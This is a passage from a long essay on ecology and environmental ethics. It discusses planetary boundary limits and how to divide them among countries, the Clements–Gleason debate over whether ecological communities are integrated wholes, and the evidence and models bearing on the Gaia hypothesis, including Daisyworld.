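| Fresh water | Land with disturbed streamflow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% |
| | Land with disturbed soil moisture | 12.4% | 50% | 22% |
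| Nutrients | Nitrogen fixed for farming, million tonnes a year | 62 | 82 | 165 |
| | Mined phosphorus spread on cropland, million tonnes a year | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation | At least 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.85 |
| Novel entities | Chemicals released without adequate testing | 0 | None set | Crossed, but not measured |
| Aerosols | Difference in haze between hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
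| Ozone layer | Thickness, Dobson units | At least 277 | 263 | 286 |

The rise from three crossed limits to seven overstates how much the planet has changed since 2009. The limit on synthetic chemicals was set only after 2009, and because it was set at zero, it was certain to be crossed. The ocean limit, a minimum saturation of aragonite, was raised. Corals and many shellfish build with this mineral, and lower saturation makes building harder. In 2009 the limit was 2.75, which was 80 per cent of the estimated pre-industrial level. By 2025 it was 2.86, apparently because researchers had raised their estimate of that level. The ocean has become more acidic since 2009, but the latest reading, 2.84, would still be within the original limit.

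PIK's *Planetary Health Check 2026 finds mounting pressures across Earth’s life support systems* (2026) reports that all seven processes that have crossed their limits continue to worsen. The readings for nutrients and fresh water are the same as in 2025, so for those processes the claim must be based on longer trends.

### What limits protect

Limits deal well with harm that builds up from many small contributions, which a rule against breaching boundaries handles badly. A large coal power station might emit 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It takes about 7.8 billion tonnes to raise the atmospheric concentration by 1 ppm, and oceans and plants absorb roughly half of what people emit, so the power station adds less than a thousandth of a ppm. Nobody could show that this increase breached the boundary of a particular person or reef. Under a limit, the power station's emissions still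 count towards the total, along with those of every other power station.

Researchers can also set a limit without deciding whether a forest is an individual or where it ends. A numerical limit is much less vague than a right to "flourish", the word that troubled the judge in the Lake Erie case.

But a limit doesn't identify a victim. The world can exceed the nitrogen limit without anyone knowing which lagoon was harmed or whose fertilizer was responsible. Limits also don't take consent into account. A logging road has the same effect on the global area of forest whether villagers welcome it or spend years fighting it.

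Serious local damage can also occur while the global figure stays within its limit. The control variable for aerosols, which are fine particles such as soot and dust, is the difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres. That difference is 0.06, below the limit of 0.10. But over South Asia, haze has reached 0.32 on the same scale, above a proposed regional limit of 0.25, and Globaïa reports that it is weakening the monsoon rains. Because the global variable is a difference, it would improve if the southern hemisphere became more polluted.

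The limit on extinctions likewise takes no account of particular cases. If the Earth has eight million species, a rate of 10 per million species-years allows 80 extinctions a year, whichever species they are. Someone who deliberately sterilized the last sixty birds on an island would barely affect the figure. An index of local ecosystem condition might register the loss, and a law protecting the species could forbid the sterilization. Sakschewski and colleagues describe the framework as a complement to such measures, not a replacement.

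The framework's purpose also limits what it can justify. Rockström and colleagues wanted to define a "safe operating space for humanity", so their reason for limiting extinctions is that people need a stable Earth. Like the Gaia hypothesis, the framework assumes that living things help keep the Earth stable, but it doesn't attribute moral standing to the planet or its species.

### Limits without thresholds

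Several ecologists have objected that some of the limits suggest a global tipping point where none is likely to exist. In 2013 Barry Brook and colleagues argued that life on land could tip as a whole only if every region responded similarly to the same pressure, or if regions were so closely connected that a collapse in one spread to the others. They thought neither was true. A lake in Finland can turn green within a season without making a lake in Kenya more likely to do the same. If thousands of local changes happen at different times, the global total changes smoothly, and there is no obvious place to put a limit. Brook and colleagues also worried that people would become complacent below a supposed tipping point and fatalistic above it.

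José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm made a harsher criticism in 2018, arguing that a "safe operating space" for biodiversity was too vague to be useful and encouraged harmful policies. A government might, for instance, treat any gap between the current extinction rate and the limit as an allowance to use up.

Rockström, Richardson, Steffen and Georgina Mace replied that the framework had never assumed that every process has a global threshold. The 2009 paper had listed biodiversity, land use and fresh water among the processes with no known global threshold. They argued that in these cases local losses add up and leave the Earth less able to absorb other shocks, and that a limit therefore marks rising risk and does not mean that damage below it is acceptable. Montoya and colleagues asked in response why anyone should call it a planetary boundary if it was not planetary and the boundary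 was undefined.

Rockström and colleagues are right about what they originally wrote, but their defence makes the limit on extinctions look more like a policy choice than a discovery. Richardson has compared crossing a limit to having high blood pressure, which raises the risk of a heart attack without making one certain. Doctors know how risk rises with blood pressure because they have followed thousands of patients, but nobody has watched similar planets lose species at different rates. A limit of 10 may still be sensible, since any serious effort to meet it would prevent many extinctions, but the evidence for that number is much weaker than the evidence for 350 ppm.

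In November 2026, Su, Rockström and colleagues suggested limits for ice, snow and frozen ground, which Globaïa describes as a candidate tenth boundary. They set each limit at the edge of the Holocene range of conditions, so the limits do not depend on thresholds. For sea ice the minimum is 19.8 million square kilometres, and the area in 2024 was 16.5 million. This method makes the choice of number less arbitrary, but it assumes that leaving the Holocene range is dangerous, which is more plausible for ice sheets than for some other measurable quantities.

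### Dividing a limit among many actors

The limits apply to the whole world, but governments, companies and farmers decide how much to emit or how much land to clear. Somebody therefore has to divide each limit among them, and Earth science cannot determine what share is fair.

Suppose two countries have 100 million people each. Country A fixes 10 million tonnes of nitrogen a year for 50 million hectares of cropland, and country B fixes 0.5 million tonnes for 20 million hectares. The world must cut its total from 165 million tonnes to 62 million. With a world population of 8.2 billion and 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, three simple rules give very different allowances, in millions of tonnes:

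| Rule | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone cuts by the same percentage | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| Equal shares per person | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Equal shares per hectare of cropland | 1.9 | 0.78 |

The equal percentage cut rewards A for its past excess and could leave B unable to feed itself. Equal shares per person would let B use about 50 per cent more, but A would have to cut its use by 92 per cent, which might reduce harvests that other countries rely on. If A imports much of its food from B, it also matters whether the nitrogen counts against the country that grows the food or the one that eats it. *Environmental footprint family to address local to planetary sustainability* suggests comparing footprints, which measure resource use and emissions, with the planetary limits. That would help with the accounting, but people would still have to choose a rule.

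Carbon dioxide is harder to divide among countries because there is no allowance left. The air contains about 590 billion tonnes more of it than it would at 350 ppm, so countries would be dividing responsibility for the excess. They could do so by past emissions, wealth or population, and each method favours different countries.

Dividing the limit on extinctions among countries makes even less sense. If each country's share were proportional to the number of species it had, a country with a tenth of the world's species would be allowed to cause a tenth of the permitted extinctions, and the limit would not specify which species it could destroy.

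## How tightly bound are ecological communities? Clements, Gleason and the evidence since

The planetary limit on extinctions gives every species equal weight. How much the loss of a species affects its neighbours depends on how closely they rely on one another, which ecologists have debated for over a century. A marsh might count as a whole that can break down if its plants and animals depend on one another. But if they live together only because each tolerates wet ground, it is hard to see what a duty to the marsh would add to duties to its members.

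### Clements and the growing formation

Clements (1916) made the strongest claim for dependence. In *Plant succession*, he argued that the mature vegetation of a climatic region, such as prairie or deciduous forest, is an organism that arises, grows, matures and dies, and that can reproduce itself after damage.

In Clements's account, something lays the ground bare, seeds arrive, some take root, the plants compete, they alter the place where they grow, and eventually the vegetation stabilizes. The vegetation changes mainly because the plants alter their surroundings. In a shallow pond, water plants drop debris that builds up the bottom until reeds can root there. The reeds trap silt, the ground rises, and sedges, shrubs and finally trees move in. Each stage creates conditions that suit its successors better than itself. Clements thought that climate determined the final stage, so bare rock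 and open water in the same region should eventually become the same kind of forest.

Huneman (2025), in *The Chicago school of ecology's evolutionary superorganism and the clements-wright connection*, traces the analogy's later history. Clements and Victor Shelford extended it to animals in 1939. Ten years later, a group of ecologists in Chicago based it on evolution instead of physiology and drew systematic parallels between cells, organisms and communities. Their synthesis collapsed during the 1950s, as ecologists began to explain a population's size by its own density.

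### Gleason and the sorting of seeds

Gleason (1926), in *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association*, began with how seeds spread and survive. Plants scatter seeds in all directions, mostly nearby and occasionally far away, and a seed grows only if it lands where the light, moisture and temperature suit it. The vegetation of any spot therefore depends on which seeds happen to arrive and which of them can survive there. Gleason concluded that each species is "a law unto itself", and that a plant association (a recognizable type of vegetation, such as beech and maple forest) forms when species with separate histories happen to grow in the same place.

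In one example, Gleason imagined people digging several pools with the same physical conditions in farmland, far from any natural marsh. Wind and birds bring cattails to one pool, bulrushes to another and irises to a third, so within a few years the pools look different. When they silt up, one may become a willow thicket and another a small meadow, again depending on which plants arrive. Clements's regular sequence of stages does not allow for these differences.

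Gleason also described the forest on the Mississippi floodplain. Each mile looks like the next, but a few species drop out and a few others appear, and after several hundred miles almost the whole flora has changed. Nobody would call the two ends the same association, but there is no natural place to draw a boundary between them.

Gleason knew that trees shade out prairie plants and that thick prairie sod keeps tree seedlings from taking hold. He claimed that a seedling responds to the shade itself, whatever casts it, and not to its membership of a community. This is compatible with a good deal of dependence among plants, which makes his position harder to refute than many of his critics supposed. Later writers often wrongly credited him with the view that plants ignore one another, or that communities are random mixtures.

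### Walking along the gradient

Conditions change gradually up a mountain or down a shore, and the two views lead to different predictions about where species' ranges should end. If communities are organisms, a whole set of species should disappear at about the same place, and another set should begin there. If each species follows its own tolerances, the limits of their ranges should be scattered along the slope or shore.

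In the 1950s Robert Whittaker looked for such edges in the Great Smoky Mountains of the eastern United States. He counted trees in plots at different elevations and from moist, sheltered valleys to dry ridges, then graphed the abundance of each species against these conditions. The curves overlapped but peaked in different places, and he found no sets of species that appeared and disappeared together. This work did much to win English-speaking ecologists over to Gleason's view.

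Surveys of other mountains have had mixed results. *Superorganisms or loose collections of species?* (Liautaud, van Nes and colleagues, 2019) reports that surveys in Costa Rica and western Mexico found no separate plant communities on the slopes, but those on Kilimanjaro and Mount Kinabalu in Borneo found clear breaks.

Whittaker had also judged his curves by eye. Shipley and Keddy (1987), in *The individualistic and community-unit concepts as falsifiable hypotheses*, objected that when dozens of overlapping ranges appear on one chart, all but the most obvious structure looks random. They derived two statistical predictions from each view. On the individualistic view, equal stretches of a gradient should contain about the same number of range limits, apart from chance, and where some species' ranges begin should be unrelated to where others end. On Clements's view, the limits should cluster,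 and the clusters of beginnings should fall in the same places as the clusters of endings.

They tested both predictions on a marsh at Breckenridge, Quebec, that slopes gently into a river. They ran 13 strips at random positions from the edge of the trees down into the marsh, divided each into 5-centimetre steps in height, and recorded which species grew in each step. The species' limits were clustered far more than expected by chance, which counted against the individualistic prediction. The results also counted against Clements, because the number of species beginning in a step was almost uncorrelated with the number ending there (0.009, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). One group of species stopped between 10 and 20 centimetres above the reference water level, and no others began there to replace them.

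Shipley and Keddy stress that they studied only one marsh. The 13 strips were a few metres apart on the same shore, so they are not independent sites. The few comparable studies they could find disagreed. Two found bunched limits, one found random limits, and one found that the upper and lower limits of different species tended to meet.

The bunching doesn't refute Gleason either, since he expected sharp edges wherever conditions change sharply. For example, ice might scour the shore up to a certain height, or the mud might run out of oxygen below a certain height. Shipley and Keddy recognized that a marsh has so many physical properties that one of them will probably change quickly wherever the limits bunch, and an ecologist can always name it as the cause. The choice of scale matters too, since limits that bunch when plotted against height may be evenly spaced when plotted against the number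 of days a year under water. They concluded that ecologists can identify the causes only by experiment, not from patterns alone.

Experiments have shown clearly that neighbours can affect where a plant lives. On granite outcrops in the south-eastern United States, the small succulent *Sedum smallii* grows in a band, with one edge set by thin, dry soil and the other by a competitor, *Minuartia uniflora*. But one species keeping another out falls far short of making the community an organism.

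### Trees that travelled separately

Lake mud preserves pollen in layers, so ecologists can follow communities through time as well as across space. Margaret Davis used such records to trace how trees spread north through eastern North America after the last ice age, and found that different species had moved at different speeds and by different routes. Chestnut reached Connecticut only about 2,000 years ago, thousands of years after oak. When Europeans arrived, the two were growing together in a forest that looked ancient and settled.

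Some earlier forests have no modern equivalent. Around 14,000 years ago, parts of the American Midwest had spruce growing with much more ash and hornbeam than any spruce forest has today. The species of the deciduous forest migrated separately for thousands of years and grew in other combinations along the way, which we would not expect if the forest were an organism in Clements's sense.

Pollen shows which trees grew near a lake, usually only to the level of genus, but not how they affected each other, so it can't establish that they grew independently. Species that come together by chance can still grow to depend on each other.

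### Dependence without matching limits

The ecologist Ragan Callaway made a related point about living plants in 1997. A gradual change in vegetation is a correlation, which doesn't establish what causes it. Plants often help one another, for instance by providing shade, and this help tends to matter more where conditions are harsh. Two species can therefore compete at one end of a gradient while one depends on the other at the harsher end.

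Imagine a shrub that grows from a damp valley floor to the top of a dry slope, and a wildflower that grows from the valley to halfway up. In the valley, the shrub takes light that the flower could use. On the slope, the flower's seedlings survive only in the shrub's shade. The two species would look independent on Whittaker's chart because their ranges end at different heights, but the flower would vanish from the slope if someone cleared the shrubs.

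Callaway's argument shows that species whose distributions end at different places need not be independent of one another. It doesn't establish how common strong dependence is. One-way help, as when a shrub helps a flower, also gives less reason to call a community a whole than mutual help does.

### Two patterns from one model

Liautaud and colleagues showed that both patterns can come from the same rules. They simulated 50 species along a smooth gradient. Each species had a *carrying capacity*, the population that a site could support if the species had it to itself, which was highest at one point on the gradient and fell away gradually on both sides. The species then competed. For two species, the model comes down to

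growth of species 1 = r × N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + αN₂) / K₁),

with a matching equation for species 2. N₁ and N₂ are the populations, K₁ is the carrying capacity of species 1, r is its growth rate when rare, and α measures how much one member of species 2 holds back species 1, compared with one more member of species 1.

If α is 0.5 in both directions, a newcomer can establish wherever its carrying capacity is more than half the resident's, so the two species coexist over a wide zone and one gradually replaces the other. If α is 1.5, a newcomer needs a carrying capacity more than one and a half times the resident's. Where neither species has that advantage, whichever arrived first excludes the other. Each site ends up with only one of the two species, and the position of the boundary between them depends on history as well as on the soil.

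With 50 species, the outcome depended on the average strength of competition and on how much it varied between pairs of species. Weak, even competition produced the pattern Gleason described. Fairly strong and very uneven competition produced sharp edges between groups of several species, even though the environment changed smoothly. The species in each group competed weakly with one another and strongly with those outside it. Very strong, even competition left a single species occupying each stretch of the gradient until another abruptly replaced it.

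The species in these groups never helped one another directly, but persisted together because they had jointly kept out species that harmed them all. Calling such a group an organism, even a rudimentary one, seems an overstatement. It does resemble one in a more limited way, because whether a species can live at a site depends on which group is already there, and a small change in conditions can cause one group to replace another.

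The model produces sharp edges with several possible outcomes only if some pairs of species hold each other back more than they hold back their own kind, and nobody knows how many real communities meet that condition.

### Measuring how far effects travel

In *How collectively integrated are ecological communities?*, Zelnik, Galiana and colleagues (2024) use a number to measure how integrated a community is, rather than choosing between Clements and Gleason. They start with a matrix, a table with a row and a column for each species. Each entry is the direct effect of one species on another's growth, divided by the second species' effect on its own growth through crowding.

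Effects also travel indirectly. If fish eat dragonfly larvae, and adult dragonflies eat the bees that pollinate a plant, then fish help the plant. To get the strength of a path like this, one multiplies the strengths of its links. Writing A for the matrix, the products A², A³ and so on contain all the paths of two links, three links and more. The net effect of each species on every other is the sum of them all:

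I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which stands for each species' effect on itself before any interaction. Long paths are usually weaker than short ones but there are many more of them, so whether the sum converges depends on the *spectral radius* of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue. This is roughly the factor by which the combined strength of all paths changes with each extra link. Zelnik and colleagues call it collectivity and write it φ. Paths contribute less than 1 per cent beyond about seven links if φ is 0.5, and beyond about 44 links if φ is 0.9. If φ is 1 or more, long paths never become weak enough to ignore, and one cannot work out a species' fate by adding up chains of cause and effect.

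Their simplest example is a consumer and its food, such as water fleas and algae in a pond. Suppose each affects the other with the same relative strength, φ, but in opposite directions. A steady supply of fertilizer is then added that would raise the algae by 1 unit if there were no fleas. The extra algae raise the number of fleas by φ times the rise in algae, and the extra fleas reduce the algae by φ times the rise in fleas. Together, these effects give a lasting rise of 1/(1 + φ²) in the algae and φ/(1 + φ²) in the fleas.

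| φ | Rise in algae | Rise in water fleas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Up to φ = 1, the fleas gain more from the fertilizer as the link gets stronger. Beyond that they gain less, which is the opposite of what someone who knew only the direct effect would predict. They graze so heavily that little of the extra algae is left to feed them.

Following the effects one round at a time shows where such predictions fail. For φ = 0.5, the estimated rise in algae is 1, then 0.75, then about 0.81, and it approaches 0.8. For φ = 2, the estimates run 1, −3, 13, −51 and never settle, even though the pond itself is stable and the actual rise is 0.2. High collectivity makes a community hard to understand piece by piece, but it does not make the community unstable.

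Zelnik and colleagues tested the measure on 5,000 simulated communities, each assembled from a pool of 50 species. When φ was low, removing a species mostly affected its direct partners. As φ rose, the removal came to affect distant species about as much as near ones, and a population's first response to a disturbance became a poor predictor of its eventual state.

They have not yet measured φ in a real community, though estimating it may not require every entry in the table. If interactions have no pattern and their strengths average zero, φ is roughly the square root of p × (S − 1) × σ², where S is the number of species, p is the share of possible links that exist and σ is the typical strength of a link. With 50 species, a fifth of the possible links and a typical strength of 0.3, φ is about 0.94. At a strength of 0.4, it is about 1.25. Modest errors in field measurements could therefore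 put a community on the wrong side of the threshold. Real food webs also have patterns, which can change φ. Strict hierarchies, for example, greatly reduce it.

A single number also doesn't show where the integration lies. Suppose an ecologist puts a pond with a φ of 2 and a wood with a φ of 0.1 into one table, and the two have no links between them. The spectral radius of the combined table is 2, the larger of the two values. So a high φ for a whole forest might come from a few tightly linked species in it.

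### Why an edge is not a sign of integration

Huneman suggested in 2014 that a group of organisms is an individual in a weak sense if its members interact more with one another than with anything outside. Many of the modules that Olesen and colleagues found in pollination networks would probably qualify. The test allows for degrees and doesn't require a membrane or a history of selection. But it is easy to pass, and the result can depend on whether one counts interactions or weights them by importance. For example, a forest stream may have hundreds of links among its own species and only one to the ocean, through salmon, but the salmon may bring in much of the stream's nitrogen.

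*Community-level cohesion without cooperation* (Tikhonov) models microbial communities that succeed or fail partly as units even though they have no visible edge. The microbes compete for several resources in a well-mixed environment and do not cooperate. When two such communities merge, as they might when people kiss, a species' chance of survival depends less on its own efficiency than on how well its original community as a whole used up the available resources. In one run with 1,023 possible species, nine survived. The fourth most efficient species died out, while the one ranked 29th persisted because the others had left resources it could live on.

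Vegetation can also change within a single step where a cliff meets a beach or one kind of rock gives way to another, even if the plants on each side have almost no effect on one another. Movement can hide an edge too, as in Liautaud and colleagues' model, where the sharp breaks between groups became gradual when seeds travelled further.

This matters for any rule that protects a place according to its boundary, because how clear an outline looks on a map is poor evidence of whether the things inside it depend on one another.

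### The fungi between the trees

Forest trees seem to be more literally connected. Many trees exchange sugar for nutrients with fungi that live on their roots, and a single fungus can join the roots of several trees. In 1997 Suzanne Simard and colleagues gave birch seedlings carbon dioxide containing one carbon isotope and Douglas fir seedlings carbon dioxide containing another. They found that carbon had passed between the two species, with the fir gaining more than it lost. Popular books and films later described forests in which "mother trees" feed their young through a shared fungal network.

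In 2023 Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema reviewed the field evidence. Jones had co-authored the 1997 paper with Simard. They found too little evidence to say that such networks are widespread in forests, or that seedlings generally benefit from them. Carbon can also move through the soil, and few field experiments had ruled this out. They found no published field evidence that mature trees favour their own offspring through the network. They also found that later papers often overstated what the original experiments had established. Simard has defended the research.

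The criticism doesn't cast doubt on the fungi's importance to individual trees. But for now, the networks are weak support for treating a forest as one thing. Even if researchers confirmed that carbon moves between trees through the fungi, it would still be unclear whether the amount was large enough to affect which trees live, and whether the transfer benefited the trees or the fungus.

### Findings that would move each side

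Hardly anyone now defends all of Clements's theory, and most ecologists accept that species interact. They still disagree about how far the effects spread. A useful experiment would remove a species from many plots and follow the others for years, including species linked to it only through one or two others. If these distant species changed about as much as its direct partners, Gleason's supporters would have good reason to reconsider. If only the direct partners changed, and the first season's changes predicted the later ones, the case for treating the community as a single unit would be much weaker.

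Ecologists need a different test to find out what maintains a sharp boundary between communities. They could move plants across the boundary and clear the neighbours from around half of them. If the plants thrived only where the neighbours had been cleared, the neighbours must have been maintaining the boundary. If they died with or without neighbours, soil or water would be the likelier cause.

The pollen record could also support Clements's view. If the same groups of trees had reassembled after each of several ice ages, despite travelling separately in between, chance arrival would be a poor explanation. But a shared climate could also have brought them together, so Clements's view would still need support from experiments.

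Results from small systems may not carry over to large ones. Ecologists commonly expect physical conditions to matter more, and interactions less, as the area grows. Zelnik and colleagues do not settle how φ changes with scale.

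## Does the biosphere regulate itself, and does it have a Markov blanket?

The largest ecological system is the biosphere, meaning all living things together with the air, water, soil and rock that they affect. Supporters of the Gaia hypothesis argue that it keeps the Earth fit for life. If they are right, then on the view that protection should follow self-maintenance, the biosphere has a better claim to protection than most of the forests and reefs inside it. More recently, some theorists have argued that the biosphere also has a Markov blanket, though it could have one without regulating itself, or regulate itself without having one.

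### The Gaia hypothesis

Lovelock and Margulis (1974), in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, proposed that life took control of the planet's environment soon after it began, and that "this homeostasis by and for the biosphere has persisted ever since". Their main evidence was that for more than three billion years the Earth had always had liquid water and its acidity had never been far from neutral, although the radiation reaching it had changed a great deal.

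Lovelock was also struck by how far the Earth's atmosphere is from chemical equilibrium. Boyle (2025) illustrates this in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*. Samples of the Earth's air and surface rock sealed in a container for 10,000 years would react and change considerably in composition, while Martian samples would stay much the same. Living things keep the Earth's atmosphere out of equilibrium by continually replacing the gases that react away.

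People have used the name "Gaia" for claims of very different strength:

- Life and its environment affect each other. Hardly anyone disputes this.
- The waste products of organisms happen to keep the planet habitable. The biologist Tyler Volk defends this version.
- Life regulates the planet within limits that it can tolerate. Lovelock (1989) put the hypothesis this way, with conditions held at a state "tolerable for the biota".
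- Life keeps conditions at their best for life. The 1974 paper came close to this, since it described conditions as never having varied from the most favourable ones.

In *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, Hermida and Okasha (2025) count Volk's version as a rejection of Gaia, because nobody denies that life contributes to habitability. They think the dispute is about whether life regulates the environment for its own benefit or the benefit is a lucky side effect.

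### Daisyworld

Critics complained that regulation on this scale would require foresight or planning by organisms. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, answered with a model of an imaginary planet, Daisyworld, where only black and white daisies grow and the sun slowly brightens. Both kinds of daisy grow at a rate β that depends on the local temperature T, in degrees Celsius:

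β = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²

Growth is fastest at 22.5 °C and stops at 5 °C and 40 °C. If a species covers a share a of the planet, that share changes at the rate

a × (xβ − γ),

where x is the share of bare ground and γ is the death rate, which Watson and Lovelock set at 0.3. The planet's average temperature, Tₑ, follows from the balance between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it radiates:

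σ(Tₑ + 273)⁴ = S × L × (1 − A)

Here σ is a physical constant, S is 917 watts per square metre, L is the sun's relative brightness, and A is the planet's albedo, the share of sunlight it reflects. Black daisies reflect 25 per cent, bare ground 50 per cent and white daisies 75 per cent. Darker patches are warmer, and with the values Watson and Lovelock chose, black daisies are always 10 degrees warmer than white ones.

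When both populations are steady, both must be growing at the same rate. Since the growth curve is symmetrical, this can happen only if the black daisies are at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C, however bright the sun is. The growth rate is then about 0.92, and a third of the planet stays bare. The sun's brightness affects only how the two species divide the rest. Solving the equations for three levels of brightness gives these results:

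| Sun's brightness, L | Temperature without life | Temperature with daisies | Black daisies | White daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6 °C | 24.6 °C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 26.9 °C | 21.8 °C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.9 °C | 20.1 °C | 10% | 58% |

A brighter sun warms every patch of ground. This brings the white daisies closer to their best temperature and takes the black ones further from theirs, so white daisies spread, the planet reflects more light, and it cools to slightly below its earlier temperature. The two species can coexist while the sun's luminosity, L, is between about 0.74 and 1.36. Over that range, a lifeless planet would warm from 5 °C to 51 °C, while Daisyworld cools from 26 °C to 19 °C.

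Watson and Lovelock then supposed that white clouds formed over the black daisies, so that both species cooled the planet and the two colours no longer corrected each other. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still kept the temperature fairly steady, because daisies grow more slowly both above and below their best temperature. Whichever way they push the temperature, they eventually reach a point where more daisies mean slower growth.

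Boyle thinks Daisyworld assumes too much of what it was meant to explain. In the model, the daisy that benefits from a hot spell is also the one that cools the planet, but nothing in evolution guarantees this. If white daisies preferred cold and black ones preferred heat, white daisies would cool the planet as they spread, which would help them spread further. One reply is that every species has limits, so it would stop spreading before it made the planet uninhabitable. That may often be true, but a species that stops cooling the planet only when it is close to freezing would regulate the temperature poorly for other species.

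Watson and Lovelock called any extrapolation to the Earth "rather tenuous", and offered only a sketch of how regulation might work there. If life removes carbon dioxide from the air, a cold spell that reduces biological activity would let carbon dioxide build up and warm the planet again.

### A planet without rivals or offspring

In a 1981 review of Lovelock's first book, the biochemist Ford Doolittle raised what became the standard objection. Natural selection can explain why bees keep their hive at a good temperature, because colonies that did this well left more descendants. A planet has no rivals and leaves no offspring, so selection cannot have shaped it in this way.

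Selection among organisms doesn't obviously explain self-regulation either. Some plankton release a gas that helps clouds form, and clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Suppose making the gas uses some of a cell's energy and gives the cell no other advantage. The cooling benefits every cell in the ocean, so cells that save energy by not making the gas will leave more descendants. Daisyworld avoids this problem because a daisy's colour affects the daisy itself, but the regulation is then a side effect.

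Doolittle has since changed his mind about whether Gaia could be compatible with Darwin. In *Darwinizing Gaia* (Doolittle, 2025) he argues that things can undergo selection by lasting longer than their rivals, even if they never reproduce. He compares the history of life to a chemostat, a vessel that keeps a population of growing cells at a constant density. A mutation might make a cell's descendants vary in the temperature they prefer. This variation is a handicap while the vessel stays at one temperature. If the temperature fluctuates, the varied group is more likely to have some survivors, so it may outlast the others because of its variation, a property that no single cell has.

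All known life descends from a single ancestral population, which Doolittle thinks must have had competitors. On this account, the living part of Gaia is the lineage that outlasted the others, perhaps partly because its members shared a biochemistry and so could eat one another and exchange genes.

Hermida and Okasha accept that persistence alone can produce selection within a population. But Gaia's competitors must have died out very early, before most of the features that Gaia is supposed to explain had evolved. Since then there has been only one biosphere, so nobody can tell selection from luck. They compare this to a single toss of a coin slightly biased towards heads. If it lands heads, it is quite unclear how anyone could tell whether the bias or chance was responsible.

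Another of Doolittle's ideas does supply something like a population. In 2018 he and Andrew Inkpen suggested that selection acts on nutrient cycles, under the slogan "it's the song, not the singer". The modern nitrogen cycle has lasted about 2.7 billion years, although the species that carry out its steps have changed. While the cycle runs, any microbe that can perform one of its steps can live by doing so, and such microbes therefore continue to evolve. There are several cycles, and some may last longer than others because of how they affect their surroundings.

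It is hard to say where one cycle ends and another begins, or whether two cycles are competing. Boyle proposes to identify a cycle partly by a distinct effect on climate or chemistry that influences how long the cycle lasts. After oxygen built up in the air, for example, oxygen-tolerant versions of several cycles displaced older ones. Boyle concedes that such competition favours conditions that suit the winners, which may not suit life as a whole. The rise of oxygen was presumably very bad for many microbes already alive.

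### Repeated resets

In 2018, Tim Lenton and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, in which life sometimes damages its environment so badly that most life dies. The survivors spread and form a new arrangement, which may be stable or may soon collapse. Stable arrangements last longer, so an observer who arrives at a random time will probably find one. Arthur and Nicholson's *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) describes this version of Gaia as a kind of observer effect.

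This explains why we might find ourselves in a stable period, but not why regulation would improve. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that improvement requires memory, meaning that each state must resemble the one before. His example is a lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit the right combination. If each wheel stays fixed once it shows the right letter, the lock opens in about ten minutes, even if the letters have to be found in order. This improvement happens in a single lock, without reproduction.

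For a planet, the memory would be the species that survive a catastrophe in refuges or as dormant seeds. Each recovery could then start with a richer stock of organisms than the last. In *A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023), Arthur and Nicholson argue that stable periods therefore tend to get longer.

This is harder than the lock analogy suggests, because a correct wheel stays in place, whereas a mass extinction may destroy the species that were keeping conditions stable. Boyle objects that the argument relies on the disputed claim that diversity makes ecosystems more stable. Life must also survive every reset. If each reset carried a 10 per cent risk of ending all life, the chance of surviving ten would be about 35 per cent.

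Hermida and Okasha add that resets would not be natural selection even if they worked. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which every child in a school class is good at music, either because the school trained each child or because it admitted only musical children. Resets resemble the training because they explain how a single biosphere changed, whereas natural selection resembles selective admission because it explains why a population has these members and not others. This is a good reason not to call the Earth's regulation an adaptation, but it leaves open whether the regulation exists.

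### The case from the Earth's history

The Earth system scientist Toby Tyrrell has made the most detailed case that the evidence does not support Gaia. As Boyle summarizes it, Tyrrell argues that an atmosphere out of chemical balance shows only that life affects the air, not that it regulates anything. New forms of life have changed the climate and chemistry in ways at least as likely to harm life as to help it. Ice has covered most or all of the planet more than once. Plants would probably grow more overall if the Earth were slightly warmer and had more carbon dioxide, so life does not seem to be keeping temperature or carbon dioxide at the best level for plant growth. Tyrrell concludes that life has lasted this long partly through luck.

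These points seriously weaken the claim that life keeps conditions at their best. They count less against the weaker claim in Lovelock's 1989 paper, since even a frozen planet recovered. Gaia's supporters reply that regulation can be imperfect and may have improved over time. But if they count every recovery as a success and every disaster as a temporary lapse, it is hard to see what possible history of the Earth would count against their view. Boyle asks how anyone should weigh the recoveries against the disasters.

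Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, ask whether Earth needed life to regulate its temperature. They modelled a lifeless Earth from 50 million to 5 billion years after its formation, including its core, mantle, crust, ocean and climate. Volcanoes add carbon dioxide to the air, and the weathering of rock removes it. Because weathering is faster when the planet is warm, the two processes act as a thermostat without life.

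By 4.5 billion years, the sunlight reaching the model planet had increased by 45 per cent, but its surface still had liquid water. The model matched 17 of 19 measured properties of the preindustrial Earth within the measurement errors and narrowly missed the other two, both measures of ocean chemistry. The model's atmosphere had almost exactly the right amount of carbon dioxide, but no oxygen.

The match is less impressive than it sounds, because Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues adjusted the model's clouds until the average temperature came out right, at 13.8 °C. This left clouds over only 8 per cent of the planet, which they regard as unrealistically few. They also did not check the model against conditions on the early Earth, because those are too uncertain. The model gives one plausible history in which a planet like the Earth stays habitable without life. This weakens the inference from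 the Earth's long habitability to regulation by life, but it doesn't show how many lifeless planets would have stayed habitable, or whether life has made the Earth's temperature regulation better or worse.

### What active inference describes

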